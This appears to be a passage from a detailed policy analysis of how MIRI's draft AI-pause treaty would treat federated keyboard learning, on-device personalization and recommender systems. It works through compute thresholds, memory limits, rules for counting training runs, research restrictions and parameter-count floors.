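The score greatly overstates how useful phones are for training because it uses a chip's rated speed. In a test by Geyko and colleagues, an iPhone 17 Pro training with a 3-billion-parameter model processed about 85 tokens a second, which is only about 1.5 trillion operations a second (85 × 3 billion × 6). At that speed, 905 phones would need 12 weeks of continuous training to perform 10^22 FLOP, even if they lost no time exchanging updates. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days, so matching them would take about 10,000 phones.

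The clause deliberately covers distributed training, which splits a training run across many separate machines, and federated learning is one form of it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the words about performing workloads together already made distributed training illegal. Deleting the clause would exempt the keyboard, but it would also legalize training a large model on thousands of small, scattered groups of chips, which the drafters most want to stop.

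The opening words of the definition contain a plainer mistake. They cover "any set of AI chips" above the limit, without clearly requiring that the chips be related in any way. Read literally, they would make any 905 iPhones in a city a cluster. That reading can't be right, because Article V lets owners keep small numbers of chips outside declared facilities if they do not aggregate or network them into a cluster.

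### The memory limit

On April 9, 2026, MIRI announced a second limit, 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It added the limit because small groups of chips that each stayed below the computing limit but had plenty of memory could have trained a large model together over the internet.

It takes far fewer phones to exceed this limit than the first one. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone News* lists 8 GB of memory for phones with Apple's A17 Pro and A18 chips. If all of that memory counts, 160 such phones have exactly 1,280 GB, and a 161st would put the group over the limit.

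It is debatable whether a phone's memory should count as accelerator memory, because the main processor, graphics processor and NPU share one pool. The NPU does use that pool when it runs a model, so the term fits well enough. Exempting all shared memory would also leave a gap, since some desktop computers have more than 100 GB of it and an evader could buy those instead.

But the operating system and other apps take up part of a phone's memory. If only the memory available to one app counted, about 6 GB on an iPhone, the limit would allow 213 phones instead of 160.

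A better reason not to count phone memory is that memory helps an evader mainly when it is in one place, where closely connected chips can hold a large model. A network of 160 phones has 1,280 GB in total, but over ordinary internet connections each phone can still use only its own 8 GB at a time. MIRI argues for the amendment on the grounds that limiting the memory of each separate group of chips forces an evader to set up five times as many groups. The definition instead adds up the memory of the whole network.

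The amendment's wording also differs from MIRI's explanation of it. The explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", the fast, expensive kind that sits beside the processor in data-center chips and that phones don't have, while the definition uses the broader term "accelerator memory". This looks like a drafting slip, because adding up memory only among chips at the same site would keep the amendment's effect on hidden groups of data-center chips and leave phones out.

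### What Article V would require of phone owners

Once a group of phones counts as a covered chip cluster, its country has 120 days from the start of the agreement to move it into a declared facility. The country must also give the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It must announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously verify how the chips are used.

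None of this fits a group of phones that exists for a few minutes. During training, Gboard started a new round roughly every 15 minutes, mostly with different phones, so the register would be wrong long before its next update was due. A round may also include phones in several countries, while Article V makes each country responsible for the clusters within its own jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small groups of chips could move them to a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, which would work for a university's servers but not for phones.

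Article VI would affect phones that never take part in federated learning. It requires the Coalition Technical Body to track all newly produced AI chips until someone installs them in a declared cluster, and it forbids selling or transferring AI chips without the body's authorization. If an NPU makes a phone's processor an AI chip, phone sales would need that authorization.

Scher and colleagues clearly did not want this. Their notes say that smartphone chips are "easily differentiated" from AI chips, which have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized components for multiplying matrices. They also suggest monitoring only chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent (about 56 iPhones by the score above), but the treaty text has no such minimum.

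A government could argue that a phone's processor is not an AI chip, because the draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and a phone's processor does many other things. But the definition may also include hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues write that no bright line separates AI chips from others, so they rely on total computing capacity. They leave a more precise definition to an annex that does not yet exist. If that annex set a minimum computing capacity for each chip, most phones would fall outside Articles V and VI, at least until phones get faster.

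### Training data that nobody collects

Under Article IV(2)(a), the advance report on a federated training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to include "all training data", and coalition staff could refuse permission for the run if they could not see enough of that data.

In the original form of federated learning, the training text stays on people's phones, so the company doesn't have it. To comply, the company would have to collect text it had promised its users never to collect. There would also be no single training facility where the American and Chinese inspectors could approve the run.

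The advance report is also impossible because people have not yet typed most of the training text when a run begins. The same is true for recommender systems and Cursor's models. The version of *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website requires only the code and a FLOP estimate in the initial report, but it still requires access to all the data.

The notes by Scher and colleagues list personal information, health records, trade secrets and banking data among the things that the access rules should protect. The draft requires logs of who looked at what and bars inspectors from taking data away. These rules stop inspectors from leaking data after they see it, but federated learning is supposed to prevent anyone, including the company, from seeing it at all.

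Google's newer system partly eases the conflict, because it keeps the encrypted data on servers, where programs that Google has published in advance can process them. Google could in principle publish a program that gives inspectors summary statistics about the data. But the draft demands the text itself, and handing that over would defeat the purpose of the system.

Part of this is a drafting slip, which the drafters could easily fix by allowing a description of future data in place of the data. The rest follows from the approach, because inspectors want the data to see what a developer is training a model to do, and a system that hides the data from everyone also hides it from them.

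No keyboard model is close to 10^22 FLOP, so for now this conflict matters more for recommenders and for larger models that companies might train on many devices. Article II presumes that unauthorized development beyond Article IV's limits aims at superintelligence, and Article XII lets other countries respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force.

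### Research on training with ordinary devices

Article VIII restricts research as well as training, and its wording differs between versions of the treaty. The broader version, in *If Anyone Builds It*, restricts "distributed or decentralized training methods" and methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Google's work on federated learning fits the first description. The iPhone experiments by Geyko and colleagues and the Android toolkit by Geng and colleagues fit the second. CooperLLM, which trains one model across many devices with little memory, fits both.

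The treaty's research division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they made it available for monitoring. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. A paper on making keyboards learn with less battery power could end up in either class.

The current draft by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It restricts distributed methods only if they "would enable ASI [artificial superintelligence] development outside of monitored facilities." It restricts other training methods only if researchers specifically optimized them to evade the FLOP thresholds. It also permits and encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Improving a keyboard's next-word suggestions would be legal.

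MIRI's May 2026 summary still lists "distributed or decentralized AI training" among the restricted areas, without the treaty's qualification. An official working from the summary would restrict much more than one working from the treaty.

Even the narrower version leaves hard cases, because useful techniques are rarely specific to keyboards. Federated learning has to cope with slow connections and machines that drop out partway. Someone secretly training a large model on scattered hardware has the same problems, so a method for sending smaller updates helps both. The notes to the draft give research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of work that might need restricting if it made the agreement harder to verify.

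The draft also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in how they are manufactured. Apple's latest phone chip has a faster Neural Engine and uses a new 2-nanometer manufacturing process. Whether the restriction would apply to this chip depends again on whether a phone's processor counts as an AI chip, and on whether the research would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification.

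### What better wording could fix

The drafters tried to spare ordinary people. They chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home internet connection is that fast, and they note that a few old game consoles would not exceed 16 H100-equivalents. They also describe many of their numbers as guesses and concede that their definition of AI may be too broad. Their rules work well for the case they had in mind, a hobbyist with several powerful computers, but thousands of strangers whose ordinary phones train one model for a company are a different case.

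The carveouts the draft provides for would not solve the keyboard's problem. The relevant paragraph, in Article IV, covers training runs, and a keyboard's training runs are already legal. It offers no exemption from the chip rules in Articles V and VI or the research rules in Article VIII. To change those, the Coalition Technical Body would have to revise the definitions, and either the United States or China could veto the revision.

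*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article listed by the Institute for Law & AI, deals with rules that regulate a new technology through a proxy, such as a number or a technical term that stands in for the real concern. Such a rule can fail because it is carelessly drafted or because the technology changes. The MIRI draft has examples of careless drafting that a few words could repair. It includes NPUs of any size, adds up memory across a whole network, and demands training data that do not exist yet. The change to Article VIII shows that such repairs are possible without giving up the rule.

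However carefully drafters word it, a definition based on weight updates will include a keyboard that learns. A rule against secret distributed training will also cover federated learning, because the two use the same method and differ in model size, amount of computation and purpose. Inspectors can't easily see purpose, so drafters who want to exempt the keyboard will probably have to rely on model size and computation.

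The treaty restricts research partly so that it can leave people's own devices alone. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose instead to slow the research that would make such monitoring seem necessary, but some of that research would also let phones learn from their owners.

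## Would a compute threshold exempt routine updates?

A compute threshold would clearly exempt a keyboard model. It would exempt personalization on phones only if the treaty counted each phone's compute separately, and it could ban a large recommender system. The limits in the MIRI draft are convenient for testing these cases. The draft requires developers to get approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and it bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24 FLOP.

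### A keyboard model

Take a keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters, the largest size that Xu and colleagues report for Gboard. Assume that 10,000 phones take part in each round, that each phone trains on 1,000 tokens, and that training lasts 2,000 rounds. The phones then process 10,000 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^10 tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token:

6 × (6.4 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^10) ≈ 8 × 10^17 FLOP

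This is about 1/13,000 of 10^22. A single H100 running at 30 percent of its rated speed could do the same arithmetic in about 43 minutes.

Most of these assumptions overstate the compute. Google trained models of this size for 430 to 1,360 rounds, with at least 6,500 phones in each. The formula also overestimates the compute per token, because nearly half of the weights are in the table of words the model can read, and each token uses only one row of that table. The figure of 1,000 tokens per phone is a guess, but the total would reach 10^22 only if each phone trained on 13 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, in every round.

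More recent keyboard models don't change the result. Training a model with 10 million parameters for 8,616 rounds, the number used for Google's newer English model, would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP on the same assumptions, which is about 1,900 times below the threshold.

### Personal models on a billion phones

Now suppose that a phone trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens of its owner's messages and notes every month:

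6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^5 = 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP

At this rate one phone would need more than 460,000 years to reach 10^22 FLOP. Even if it trained day and night at the speed that Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone, it would need about 200 years. But if a billion phones did the same, the monthly total would be:

(1.8 × 10^15) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Each month, that exceeds the limit above which all training is banned. It is also 18 times the limit for post-training, which applies here because the model on the phone has already been pre-trained. About 5.6 million phones would reach 10^22 in a month, and 56 million would reach 10^23.

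This is an upper estimate, and nobody runs such a system today. Training only an adapter would lower the total to 1.2 × 10^24, but recalculating intermediate results to save memory would add back most of the difference. Attaching adapters only to the later layers would also save work, because the backward pass could stop early. When Geyko and colleagues adapted the last 18 of the model's 36 layers, training took about 0.6 times as long, and in a test on a server the model kept 88 percent of the overall gain in accuracy. A saving of that size would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^24, still above the ban's threshold.

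Storing the weights in 4 bits doesn't lower the count either, because the draft gives no credit for less precise numbers.

This example may assume too little text. The complete training runs on the iPhone processed 6 to 23 times as many tokens. A phone wouldn't need to process its owner's whole history every month, but an app that did would use correspondingly more computation.

### A recommender that trains all year

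For a recommender it is easier to count from the hardware. One multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time they run. Assume that a company trains its recommender for a whole year on 1,000 H100s at 30 percent of peak speed:

1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.3 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is nine times the ban's threshold and about three times the compute DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. The company would pass 10^22 FLOP after about nine hours, 10^23 after four days and 10^24 after 39 days.

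The 1,000 chips are an illustration, not a measurement of any company's system. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends the 30 percent figure for large language models and 40 percent for other models. At 40 percent, the year's total would be about 1.2 × 10^25. A recommender may achieve much less than either, because its chips spend a lot of time fetching rows from embedding tables instead of doing arithmetic. But even at 3 percent, the total would be about 9 × 10^23, just under the threshold for the ban on all training and nine times the post-training limit.

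### What counts as one run?

The keyboard stays below the threshold under almost any way of counting. Whether the phones and the recommender do depends on which updates belong to the same run, and neither Article II nor Article IV of the draft specifies how to add up separate updates.

Article II is ambiguous about which updates belong to the same training run. It calls post-training a training run of its own, which suggests that each later update is a new run whose compute count starts at zero. But its examples of a training run include large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings to find the best one. If all those versions count as one run, a billion phones that each adapt the same model might count as one run too.

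Drafters could count compute per device, which would exempt every phone but also nearly everything else. In the recommender example, each H100 performs only 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, just below the 10^22 threshold, so a company could use 100,000 chips for a year without needing approval. A per-device count could work only for phones and similar consumer devices, which the treaty would then have to define.

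Counting compute **per model**, with all its copies, catches large training runs but gives an odd result for personalization on phones. It adds up the work of a billion phones to get 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although no phone learns anything from another and each phone's model has had only a tiny amount of extra training.

It makes more sense to count all updates that end in the same weights. This rule would add together the computation from every phone in federated learning, because their updates are combined in one model, but would count each phone's personalized model separately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a similar rule for the EU's AI Act. It would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model that a company finally deploys.

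The difficulty with this rule is that it counts pre-training compute. If the model on the phone was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for its size, its pre-training took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Every phone would then start above the 10^22 threshold, and the owner's first personal update would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To avoid this, the rule has to restart the count after pre-training or leave out small additions.

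Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators count fine-tuning toward a threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose 15 percent because fine-tuning improved a language model's pre-training performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. For the phone, 15 percent is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take more than a million years of monthly updates. The cutoff hardly works for the recommender, because nobody can say when its original training stopped. If the original training was the first month, later updates would start to count after four and a half days.

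A percentage threshold can also exempt updates that matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of math problems from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent of the original training compute. They also estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That was 1 percent of the model's pre-training compute, so the 15 percent rule would not cover it, but it is 3.5 times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training.

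Counting **per operator** adds up everything a company trains. Twenty keyboard models of the size above come to about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is still tiny, but Google also trains much larger models, and the combined total would put the keyboard models over any limit. The rule would also penalize companies that do small training jobs for many customers. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. A provider that did this for 10,000 customers would reach 6 × 10^22 FLOP, even though no customer's model came near the threshold. For personal phones, the treaty would also have to settle whether the operator is the phone's owner or the company that wrote the software.

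Finally, drafters could count compute **per time window**, such as a month or a year. A window doesn't determine which compute to add up, so they would have to combine it with one of the other rules. The last row of the table combines a one-month window with the same-weights rule.

| Counting rule | Keyboard | Personal models on a billion phones | Recommender on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per device | 4 × 10^10 per phone per round: exempt | 1.8 × 10^15 a month: exempt | 9.4 × 10^21 per chip per year: exempt |
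| Per model, with all copies | 8 × 10^17: exempt | 1.8 × 10^24 a month: banned | 9 × 10^24 a year: banned |
| All updates that end in the same weights | 8 × 10^17 plus a small amount of pre-training: exempt | 1.8 × 10^15 a month: exempt if pre-training doesn't count | 9 × 10^24 a year: banned |
| Per operator | Exempt alone, but not with Google's other models | Exempt if the operator is the owner, banned if it is the software company | 9 × 10^24 a year or more: banned |
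| Same weights, one-month window | 8 × 10^17 at most: exempt | 1.8 × 10^15: exempt | 7.7 × 10^23: needs approval, or banned if it is post-training |

Drafters would also have to decide which operations to include and what counts as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some measuring software treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers usually count two. Totals for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two.

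Erben and colleagues would count a computation toward training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this test to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to learn from it. Both count under their test, since the games were useful mainly for training that particular program.

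The same test gives a stranger result for Cursor's coding models, which learn from how programmers react to the current version's suggestions. Those suggestions depend on the model's current state, so the test seems to include the computation that produced them. But Cursor would have run that computation anyway, because its customers pay for the suggestions. Under a rule that includes it, a popular product would have a larger training run than an unpopular one, even if both made identical updates.

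### Training without an end

A recommender's training has no natural end, so its total FLOP eventually passes any fixed threshold. The threshold would therefore exempt its updates only temporarily.

A smaller company might train its recommender on ten H100s, few enough that the draft would leave them outside monitored facilities. At 30 percent of peak speed, its cumulative training compute would pass 10^22 FLOP after 39 days, 10^23 after about 13 months and 10^24 after almost 11 years. On each of those days the recommender would do the same job as the day before, with slightly different weights.

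The total is also a poor measure of what such a model has learned. Much of last year's training went into embeddings for videos that people no longer watch, and later updates have overwritten some of the rest. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP to train on one varied dataset over two months probably gets a much more general model than one that uses the same amount to keep up with changing tastes over several years.

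The draft also applies its lower post-training limit to systems that predate the agreement. In the example with 1,000 H100s, a company that kept updating its old recommender would exceed this limit after four days. If it deleted the weights and started again from random ones, it would have 39 days. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to delete and retrain old systems, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend.

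Erben and colleagues recognize that continuous training makes it unclear what counts as a separate training run. They recommend that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins, when they have decided how much computation to use, and report again when training is complete. But a recommender system may have started training years ago, and its operator has no plan to finish training it.

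A time window turns the threshold into a limit on average speed, so the counted total for continuous training stops growing. A service that complies this year will comply next year if it keeps the same chips. A limit of 10^22 FLOP a month allows about 13 H100s to run continuously at 30 percent of peak speed, and 10^24 a year allows about 107.

A short window would be easy to evade. Under a monthly limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could put 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into one model over a year, and could hide a prohibited run by splitting it across months. Erben and colleagues write that model training typically finishes within months, so a one-year window would cover most ordinary runs. But it would also put the large recommender back over the limit. No window separates the two, because a recommender and a language model each trained on 1,000 H100s for a year use the same amount of computation at the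 same speed.

A treaty that allows large recommenders therefore needs a criterion other than computation. The AI Act applies its threshold only to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the MIRI draft, a recommender might well qualify for a carveout, even above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto the decision to grant it.

### The wider debate about compute thresholds

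Supporters of compute thresholds have mostly defended them as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The fullest early case is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), which argued, for much the same reasons that MIRI gives, that training compute was the most suitable measure available for this purpose. Erben and colleagues support the link between compute and capability with data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs went with better next-token prediction. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, calls compute a useful proxy until measures of capability mature, and suggests using it as one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

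These arguments support the 10^22 threshold in the MIRI draft better than they support the bans. The threshold only triggers a review, so if it catches a recommender by mistake, the company has to explain what the system does, whereas a ban would require the company to stop the training.

The drafters argue that a review after training could come too late. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. This is a good reason for a strict limit on models whose abilities nobody can predict, but it is much weaker for a recommender, whose operator can show inspectors years of earlier versions that did the same job.

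Critics have mainly worried about dangerous models that a threshold would miss. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Most current policies count only the compute used to train the smaller model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. It concludes that a threshold is still useful for screening models at the training stage but can't govern what happens afterwards.

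CERRE (2025), a Brussels research center on regulation, argues that a threshold on a single quantity departs from the AI Act's original principle of regulating AI systems by what they are used for, whatever technology they use. This criticism is more relevant to routine updates than the previous one, because keyboards and recommenders have well-understood uses that a FLOP count doesn't reflect.

Some proposed fixes would make things worse for ordinary products. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider inference as well as training, and that they allow for savings of up to tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model. Both recommendations address real gaps, but a treaty that added everyday inference to the total would cover services that answer millions of users a day, and a tenfold adjustment would put a run of 10^21 FLOP at the Monitored Threshold. Drafters who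 try to catch small but powerful updates will usually catch more harmless ones too, unless they can distinguish them by something other than the amount of compute.

### Why a fixed number drifts

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites in the compute needed for a given level of capability is at the low end of the estimates. Barnett reports a range from 3 to 60 times a year. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, an authority would have to keep lowering a threshold of 10^24 FLOP:

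| Years after the start | Equivalent of 10^24 FLOP if compute needs fall 3 times a year | Equivalent if they fall 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

At the slower rate, the authority could keep up by making annual adjustments. At the faster rate, the ban threshold would fall below today's Monitored Threshold during the second year. After three years, an H100 running at 30 percent of peak speed could train a banned model in a little over four hours. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

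The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of the clusters governments must monitor shrinks at the same rate as the compute needed for training. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to fewer than two after two years at the slower rate, or to about a quarter of one H100 after one year at the faster rate. A limit that low would apply to many home computers.

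These figures assume that progress continues at its recent pace. The draft restricts research partly to slow that progress, and MIRI expects inspectors to stop developers from using newly invented algorithms in any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the restrictions worked, the thresholds might need little adjustment. But MIRI also expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, and the restrictions would not slow progress during that time.

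There is also pressure to raise thresholds, because the number of large models is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator that had to examine each one would run out of staff, so Erben and colleagues recommend raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to identify the most advanced models at any given time, so it has to rise with technical progress, whereas the MIRI draft would lower its threshold in response to the same progress because it aims to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach.

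A treaty like MIRI's would mostly lower its thresholds over time, eroding the margin that keeps routine updates exempt. If the 10^22 threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach the keyboard model's 8 × 10^17 FLOP in between eight and nine years. If it fell 60-fold a year, it would take a little over two. A threshold could also drop with little warning. Under Article III, the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change stays in force for 30 days before the United States and China have to approve it. Google's newer English model trained for 85 days, so a threshold could fall below a keyboard model's total compute while phones were still training it.

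## Would a floor on model size work better?

A floor on model size would exempt keyboard models however far the compute thresholds fall. It would work much less well for other products, because small models can now do things that once required models many times their size. There are also often two reasonable ways to count a model's parameters, and the two counts can differ by a factor of a hundred.

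A model-size floor is a number of parameters below which a rule does not apply. Google's largest federated keyboard models have about 10 million parameters, so a floor of 1 billion would be about 100 times their size. Developers choose a model's size before training starts. The size does not grow with the number of phones or training rounds, so nobody has to decide which updates belong to the same run. An inspector who has the model can check its size within seconds, because a billion weights stored at the usual 16 bits each take up 2 GB. To check a FLOP total, the inspector needs records of the model's whole training history.

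A floor on model size is harder to check when inspectors don't have the model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most set their thresholds in compute. Two of the groups they cite had considered parameter counts but preferred compute because it is easier to monitor. Inspectors can look for the space and power that chips use even if the owner doesn't cooperate, but they can't count the weights in a hidden model from outside.

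A floor would also have to appear in the articles on chips and research, because those cause the keyboard's problems under the MIRI draft. If the floor appeared only in the definition of a training run, 905 phones working together would still be a covered chip cluster. The definition of a cluster would have to exclude consumer devices that work together only on models below the floor.

### Parameter counts in earlier rules

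The best-known precedent for a size floor is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" (Federal Register, 2023). The model also had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data, without human labels), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it did.

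"Tens of billions" is too vague for a treaty, since it could mean 20 billion or 90 billion. The order used a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for its reporting requirements. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that AI researchers often use the term "foundation model" without any size requirement. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

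The European Union's precedent remains in the AI Act. According to Recital 98, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, models with "at least a billion of parameters" trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale should count as general enough to perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable a year later.

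In practice, though, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission derived this threshold from the recital's figure of a billion parameters, choosing 10^23 as roughly the compute developers use to train a model of that size on a large amount of data.

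In April 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, proposed a much stricter limit in the brief for its *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023). The brief asked entrants to draft a treaty prohibiting the training of models "(or combinations of models) with more than 500 million parameters", a third of the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The campaign published the winning entries, but no government took up the idea.

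PauseAI, a campaign group, also includes parameter count in its proposed threshold, alongside 10^25 FLOP and expected capabilities. Of these rules, only the contest brief relied on size alone.

### Why the Commission stopped counting parameters

A parameter count doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on. The Commission preferred training compute because it grows with both model size and training data, so a single threshold accounts for both.

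The Commission illustrated this with eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. Four of them show how poorly size and compute match:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

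The smallest of the four models, with 0.6 billion parameters, took more compute to train than the largest, with 3.8 billion. A floor of 1 billion parameters would exempt the smallest and cover the largest, while a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would do the opposite. All four took well over 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

If a treaty exempted every model below 1 billion parameters, a developer could train a slightly smaller one on as much data as it liked. The run would reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for all training, after about 167 trillion tokens, less than five times what the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on. The gains from more text probably shrink as a small model nears its capacity, but nobody knows how capable such a model would be, and the floor would remove the draft's limit on training it.

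### How capable small models have become

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the table has about a hundredth as many parameters, but its training took slightly more FLOP because it used 120 times as much text.

Small models have also overtaken GPT-3 on tests. GPT-3 correctly answered about 44 percent of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 2024 Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, answered about 69 percent correctly, and small models have almost certainly improved since. In 2020, a floor just below GPT-3's size would have looked cautious, but by 2024 it would have exempted a much better model.

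Test scores probably overstate the progress somewhat, since models may have been trained on similar questions. Microsoft acknowledged that Phi-3-mini is too small to store much factual knowledge and suggested connecting it to a search engine. Size therefore limits a model, but it seems to limit its knowledge more than its reasoning, and search can supply some of the missing knowledge.

Test scores don't settle the more important issue for a treaty, which is whether a small model could be dangerous. Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if every model that developers can train below it stays harmless. The same condition applies to a size floor. Barnett also notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk, so drafters have no measurement to base the floor on.

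Small models are also harder to control once they exist. According to Barnett, if a developer released a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored chips, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible. A floor would exempt the models that are easiest to copy and run on ordinary computers.

### Distillation

Some of the progress in small models comes from distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest form, the student trains on text that the teacher writes. Phi-3-mini, for example, trained partly on text written by other language models. In another form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60 percent and "couch" 35 percent, the student learns from one example that the two words are nearly interchangeable, which would otherwise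 take many sentences to learn.

Distillation weakens a size floor because the teacher's size doesn't show up in the student. It can weaken a compute threshold too. Suppose a teacher uses 32 billion parameters for each token and writes 100 billion tokens, and a student with 900 million parameters then trains on all of them once:

Writing the text: 2 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (0.9 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP

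Generating the text takes about 12 times as much compute as training the student on it. The total is still below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and the student is below a floor of 1 billion parameters.

The Commission has had to decide which compute counts when a developer checks whether a model belongs in the AI Act's most heavily regulated class. The developer has to include the compute used to generate private training text, even text it later discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, which is usually far greater.

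One reason to worry less about distillation under a treaty like MIRI's is that a student mostly inherits abilities its teacher already has, and the treaty would allow people to keep using existing teachers. Distillation would then spread the abilities of 2026's models more widely without adding much to them. But Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, and today's best models already do a growing share of AI research. If a small student could do AI research on unmonitored chips, MIRI would care about it, however few parameters it had.

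### Which parameters count?

Recommender systems have the opposite problem, because they have very many parameters and few general abilities. A service with 64 billion weights for its users alone would satisfy the size condition in Biden's order. If it stored 500 weights for each of a combined 2 billion users, videos and advertisements, it would have 1 trillion, as many as the language model Kimi K2.5, but it would still only predict what people will click on or watch. A size floor would cover a large recommender and exempt a smaller language model that can write software.

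Drafters could try to solve this by counting only active parameters, those the model uses for one example. For each prediction, a recommender uses only its shared neural network and two rows of its tables. If the network has 10 million weights, the count falls from 64 billion to about 10 million, and the recommender is exempt.

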